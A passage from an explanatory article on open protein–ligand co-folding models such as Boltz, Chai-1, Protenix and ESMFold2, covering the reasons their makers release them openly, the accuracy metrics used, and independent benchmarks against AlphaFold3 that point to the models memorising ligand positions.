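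ESMFold2 comes from a different line of work. Biohub (2026), a research organisation co-founded by Priscilla Chan, released it on 27 May with a new language model in the ESM family, which Chai-1 also uses. ESMFold2 can predict complexes with or without an MSA. Biohub calls it open and "freely available to the global scientific community", but a company would still need to check the licence, because HelixFold3's makers also called their release open source even though it was for non-commercial use only.

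In *Accelerating Biomolecular Modeling with AtomWorks and RF3*, David Baker, Frank DiMaio and other academics present a shared toolkit for cleaning data, a task that took the Boltz team many late nights. They used the toolkit to train RosettaFold-3, another model similar to AlphaFold3.

### Why would a company give its model away?

Corso, Wohlwend and Passaro have since turned Boltz into a public-benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. They announced $28 million in initial funding and a partnership with Pfizer in *Science at the speed of inference*, a manifesto published by a16z, one of their investors. They say more than 100,000 scientists use their models, including some at each of the 20 largest drug companies.

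They argue for staying open partly because users test the models on far more drug projects than Boltz could run itself, and report where the predictions fail. Some users also improve the software. One wrote faster code for a part of the network that had been in use since AlphaFold2. Another, Tim O'Donnell, got better predictions for antibodies by running the model with the binding site set to one place after another along the target, then picking the result with the highest confidence.

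Boltz plans to earn money from services and tools built around its models. It charges customers for computing, and offers customised models, support and tools that chemists can use without setting up a graphics processor. According to Latent Space, it keeps some of its software private, including code that makes its hosted versions run ten times faster than the free ones. It has also promised not to develop its own drugs, so that it never competes with its customers.

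That promise largely explains why Boltz and Google chose differently. Isomorphic Labs does develop drugs, and releasing AlphaFold3's weights would give its rivals the same tool. A company that sells access to a model, as Chai now does with its later ones, has a similar reason to keep the weights, because it has to compete on service and price if customers can run the model themselves. Boltz has accepted that competition, and it is too early to know whether its business will pay for the next expensive model.

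Understanding AI doubts that the openness will last, because Boltz ultimately has an incentive to get as much money as possible from companies. In their manifesto, the founders commit to releasing "best-in-class open-source models", but on Latent Space Corso spoke more cautiously of making "some of our kind of base models" open. Becoming a public-benefit corporation does not in itself oblige Boltz to publish anything. If Boltz stopped releasing models, people could still use and improve Boltz-1 and Boltz-2 under the MIT licence, but someone else would have to train the successors.

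## How close do the open models come to AlphaFold3?

A drug company that cannot use AlphaFold3's weights loses little or no accuracy by choosing a good open model. By late 2026 the best open models score within a few points of AlphaFold3 on most tests, and some of the newest beat it on certain kinds of complex. The more serious problem is that all these models, including AlphaFold3, often fail when a ligand binds in a way unlike anything in their training data.

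### How a prediction passes or fails

The usual measure of accuracy for ligands is the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD). It is calculated by aligning the predicted and experimental structures at the binding site, then taking the square root of the average squared distance between each ligand atom's predicted and experimental positions. On PoseBusters, the ligand test in the AlphaFold3 paper, a prediction succeeds if its RMSD is below 2 ångströms (Å). For comparison, neighbouring carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart.

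Suppose a ligand has 20 atoms. The model places 17 of them 1 Å from their correct positions, but a tail of three atoms points the wrong way and each is 4 Å off. The RMSD is √((17 × 1² + 3 × 4²) / 20), or about 1.8 Å, so the prediction passes. If five of the 20 atoms were in the tail, the RMSD would be about 2.2 Å and the prediction would fail. Both predictions would mislead a chemist who wanted to modify the tail.

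A low RMSD also doesn't guarantee that the structure is physically possible. PoseBusters therefore includes software that runs checks such as whether the ligand is too close to the protein and whether it has the right chirality, or handedness. The mirror image of a drug is a different molecule and may not bind. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaFold3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1, and found that 23.4% of the predictions failed the distance check and 16% had the wrong chirality. Boltz-1x, a version of Boltz-1 that steers atoms towards physically possible positions, fixed most of these errors.

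The local distance difference test (lDDT) compares distances between nearby atoms in the prediction with the same distances in the real structure, and gives the share that agree within set tolerances. A variant, lDDT-PLI, does this for distances between the protein and the ligand, so errors in the protein around the ligand also lower the score. For two proteins, testers use DockQ, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true contacts the model predicted with how far the proteins are out of place. A score of at least 0.23 counts as acceptable, at least 0.49 as medium and at least 0.80 as high quality.

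### The developers' claims in 2024

Chai Discovery reported that Chai-1 succeeded on 77% of the 428 complexes in PoseBusters, against 76% for AlphaFold3. That lead of about four complexes doesn't show that Chai-1 is better, because a score near 76% on a set this size has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points either way. The result is still decent evidence that the two models were about equally good at this task.

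Chai also tested Chai-1 without MSAs on complexes of several proteins. The model reached an acceptable DockQ score on 69.8% of them, compared with 67.7% for AlphaFold-Multimer, which does use MSAs. A two-point gap would be within the margin of error unless the test had thousands of complexes. Matching AlphaFold-Multimer from single sequences was new, but AlphaFold-Multimer belongs to the AlphaFold2 generation, so the result doesn't show how close Chai-1 comes to AlphaFold3.

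The MIT Jameel Clinic compared Boltz-1 with Chai-1 on CASP15, the 2022 round of a contest to predict unpublished structures. For ligands, Boltz-1 scored 65% on LDDT-PLI and Chai-1 scored 40%. For protein complexes, 83% of Boltz-1's predictions had a DockQ above 0.23, compared with 76% of Chai-1's. Ligands were only a pilot part of CASP15, and later tests on far more complexes haven't shown a ligand lead nearly that large. The clinic claimed only that Boltz-1 "matches the performance of Chai-1 and, therefore, AlphaFold3". The inference to AlphaFold3 is weak because the comparisons of Boltz-1 with Chai-1 and of Chai-1 with AlphaFold3 each have a margin of error. Boltz-1 could have been several points behind AlphaFold3 without either comparison showing it.

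Myat, Wankowicz and colleagues (2024) published an early outside review of the Chai-1 preprint on 13 December 2024 on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints. Wankowicz had co-written the open letter about AlphaFold3. The reviewers called Chai-1 open source and described its superiority to AlphaFold3 as its authors' claim. Chai's first terms had banned benchmarking on its server, but by then anyone could download the model under Apache 2.0 and test it.

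### What independent tests found

*PoseX* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 methods on 718 complexes published between 2022 and the start of 2025. Among the methods that weren't given the binding site, AlphaFold3 came first with 60.3%, followed by Protenix with 56.3% and Chai-1 with 56.1%. The margin of error is again nearly four points, so this test alone doesn't settle whether AlphaFold3 was better. But Škrinjar and colleagues also found it slightly ahead of the same two models and Boltz-1 on a different, larger set, so the small lead was probably real.

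SurfDock, a specialised docking program, did much better in PoseX, with 78.0%. Its task was easier, because the testers gave it the location of the pocket and the experimental structure of the protein, already shaped around the ligand. Jiang and colleagues also built a harder test of 1,312 cases for docking programs, in which the protein structure comes from a complex with a different ligand. Drug chemists usually have to work from such structures, because nobody has yet solved one with their new compound in it.

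AlphaFold3's early lead was clearer on antibodies. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* compared it with Boltz-1 and Chai-1 on antibodies and T-cell receptors, another kind of immune protein, using 100 predictions per complex from each model. AlphaFold3 generally did best on all three classes of target. It also led at first on FoldBench, a set of about 1,500 targets that SBGrid's *FoldBench* page describes as having little similarity to known structures. According to *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*, AlphaFold3 reached an acceptable score on 47.9% of FoldBench's antibody complexes, well ahead of the other models.

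In February 2026 ByteDance claimed that Protenix-v1 beat AlphaFold3 with the same training cutoff, model size and inference budget, according to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (Elton and Estep, 2026). These are the right things to hold equal, because newer training data or extra predictions would give either model an advantage.

*Co-Folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) independently tests AlphaFold3, Protenix-v1 and two other new models, ESMFold2 and OpenDDE, on part of FoldBench. Each model received MSAs and made 25 predictions per complex, and the researchers scored the one with the highest confidence. Models that can use templates received only those published by AlphaFold3's training cutoff. The margins in the last column are rough estimates based on the number of interfaces, the places where two molecules meet.

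| Type of complex | Interfaces | AlphaFold3 | Protenix-v1 | ESMFold2 | OpenDDE | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein and ligand | 526 | 61.2% | 62.7% | 64.3% | 55.3% | ±4 points |
| Two proteins | 274 | 74.1% | 74.5% | 75.9% | 74.1% | ±5 points |
| Antibody and target | 170 | 52.4% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 59.4% | ±7.5 points |

Protenix-v1 got eight more ligands right than AlphaFold3, one more pair of proteins, and eight fewer antibodies. These results amount to a tie and don't support the claim that Protenix-v1 is better. Jang and colleagues also tested the models on some of the least familiar ligand complexes from Škrinjar's set, where AlphaFold3 scored 28.9% and Protenix-v1 scored 21.1%. These percentages are consistent with a subset of 90 complexes, in which case the difference would be seven complexes.

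A tie is good news for a company choosing a model. OpenDDE's result on antibodies is even better news, though it did worst on ligands. The models also make different mistakes. When Jang and colleagues combined the pair representations of all four, OpenDDE's success rate on antibodies rose from 59.4% to 68.2%.

Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* reports that Protenix-v2, OpenDDE and ESMFold2 beat AlphaFold3 in the company's own tests. Tamarind was sceptical at first because it had seen many models fall short of their makers' benchmarks. It sells access to models like these, so it has an interest in the result, but Jang's figures for OpenDDE on antibodies are consistent with its findings.

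### How the settings change the result

Naughton compared Boltz-1 and Chai-1 in November 2024 on ten recent complexes, nearly all containing antibodies. Boltz-1 used MSAs, while Chai-1 ran in its default mode without them. Naughton scored both the separate chains and the whole complex by TM-score, which measures similarity in overall shape from 0 to 1. For an antibody fragment bound to a hepatitis B protein, both models predicted the separate chains well, scoring above 0.9, but positioned them wrongly relative to each other, scoring 0.35 (Boltz-1) and 0.29 (Chai-1) on the whole complex.

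Naughton found Chai-1 and Boltz-1 very close, with Boltz-1 ahead in a couple of cases. Joshua Meier of Chai then suggested turning on MSAs to make the comparison fairer. In the rerun, Chai-1 matched Boltz-1 on the hepatitis B complex and beat it on another, which removed most of Boltz-1's apparent advantage. Ten complexes were too few to rank two such similar models anyway. But the MSA setting can also skew a much larger test, and Morehead and Cheng (2024) found that leading models of this kind rely heavily on MSAs for their accuracy.

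The number of predictions matters most for antibodies. In Jang's test, AlphaFold3's average prediction was acceptable for 43.3% of antibody complexes, but picking the most confident of 25 raised this to 52.4%. The same procedure made no real difference for ligands. Elofsson (2025) found in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* that AlphaFold3 was slightly better than AlphaFold2 on protein complexes, but the gap disappeared when AlphaFold2 was allowed a very large number of attempts.

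Some tests also count a success if any of the 25 predictions is right. On an enterovirus protease, OpenBind-0 scored 92.2% by that rule and 73.8% when only its top choice counted, according to Colbert. A chemist with no experimental structure can't tell which of the 25 is right, so the lower figure is closer to the success rate they would get.

One model can outperform another largely because its training data is more recent, rather than because of its design. Boltz-2 was trained on structures published up to June 2023, almost two years after AlphaFold3's cutoff. *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* found that Boltz-2 was the most accurate model on a set of peptides (short protein chains) that overlapped with its training data. On complexes without that overlap, it was slightly less accurate than AlphaFold3.

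Old test sets have the same problem. The Astex set dates from 2007, so its structures were public long before AlphaFold3, Protenix or Chai-1 was trained. In PoseX, all three models scored above 80% on Astex but 56% to 60% on the newer complexes.

### Do the models cope with unfamiliar binding?

A test set of only new structures can still be easy, because many new structures closely resemble old ones. Škrinjar and colleagues collected 2,600 protein–ligand systems published after September 2021 and compared each with the training data. They counted two systems as similar only if the ligands, their positions and the pockets were all similar. All four models were much less accurate on systems that were less similar to the training data. They concluded that the models largely memorise ligand positions.

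The models usually found the right pocket, even in the less familiar systems, but positioned the ligand incorrectly. This error matters a great deal in drug discovery, where a chemist often already knows the pocket and wants to see how a new kind of molecule fits. The models did somewhat better with common natural molecules, which appear in the training data bound to many different proteins. Boltz-2 was trained on more than 25,000 extra structures, which made more of the test systems familiar but did not seem to help with the unfamiliar ones.

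AlphaFold3's small lead in this test may be slightly inflated. A review of the 2025 preprint, *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, pointed out that DeepMind had used structures from late 2021 to January 2023 to choose the final version of AlphaFold3, and that some of those structures could also be in the test set.

Another experiment, by Masters and colleagues, supports the idea of memorisation. They changed the amino acids lining a binding site to glycine, which is too small to hold the ligand, or to phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the space. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* reports that AlphaFold3 still tended to put the ligand there, although a model that had learned the physics would have moved it.

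Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*. They had solved hundreds of structures of ligands bound to Mac1, part of a coronavirus protein, but had not yet published them, so no model could have been trained on them. On the 489 structures good enough for the test, AlphaFold3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70% of ligands within 2 Å. Boltz-2 placed 53%, despite its later training cutoff, and a conventional docking program placed 40%. AlphaFold3 did about as well on ligands unlike those in its training data as on the others.

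The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kim and colleagues compared the ligands' chemical formulas, while Škrinjar and colleagues compared how ligands sit in the pocket. The Mac1 ligands were new molecules, but they all bound in one site, mostly in a few typical ways. As many as 326 Mac1 structures were public before the models' cutoffs, so the models had plenty of chances to learn the site. AlphaFold3 rarely predicted the unusual shapes that some ligands forced the protein into, and it missed all 20 cases in which a loop swung open.

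This is fairly good news for a team that already has structures of its target and is working through variants of a compound. It is much less useful to a team starting on a new target, as OpenBind's 717 new structures show. They cover an enzyme called FatA and the enzymes that dengue and Zika viruses use to copy their RNA. On FatA, Protenix-v1 got at least one of 25 predictions right for 39.4% of the ligands, compared with 28.2% for OpenBind-0 and 14.5% for a preview of OpenFold3. On the viral enzymes, success rates were below 10% even with 25 attempts. These enzymes are flexible and unlike most of the training data, and the models often missed the pocket altogether.

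The models' confidence scores only partly help a user tell when a prediction is wrong. Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, analysed 25 predictions per complex from seven models, including AlphaFold3, Chai-1 and OpenFold3. The most confident prediction was right 60.4% of the time, and a random one 58.6%. In about three-quarters of cases all 25 were right or all 25 were wrong, so no method of choosing among them could have helped.

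Checking whether the 25 predictions agree with one another worked better. When all were right, the ligand positions differed by 0.30 Å on average, compared with 3.11 Å when all were wrong. Broster and colleagues turned this agreement into a score, which ranked a correct prediction above an incorrect one 87% of the time, against 76% for the usual confidence score. The method requires running a model 25 times but no training, though a model will sometimes give the same wrong answer every time.
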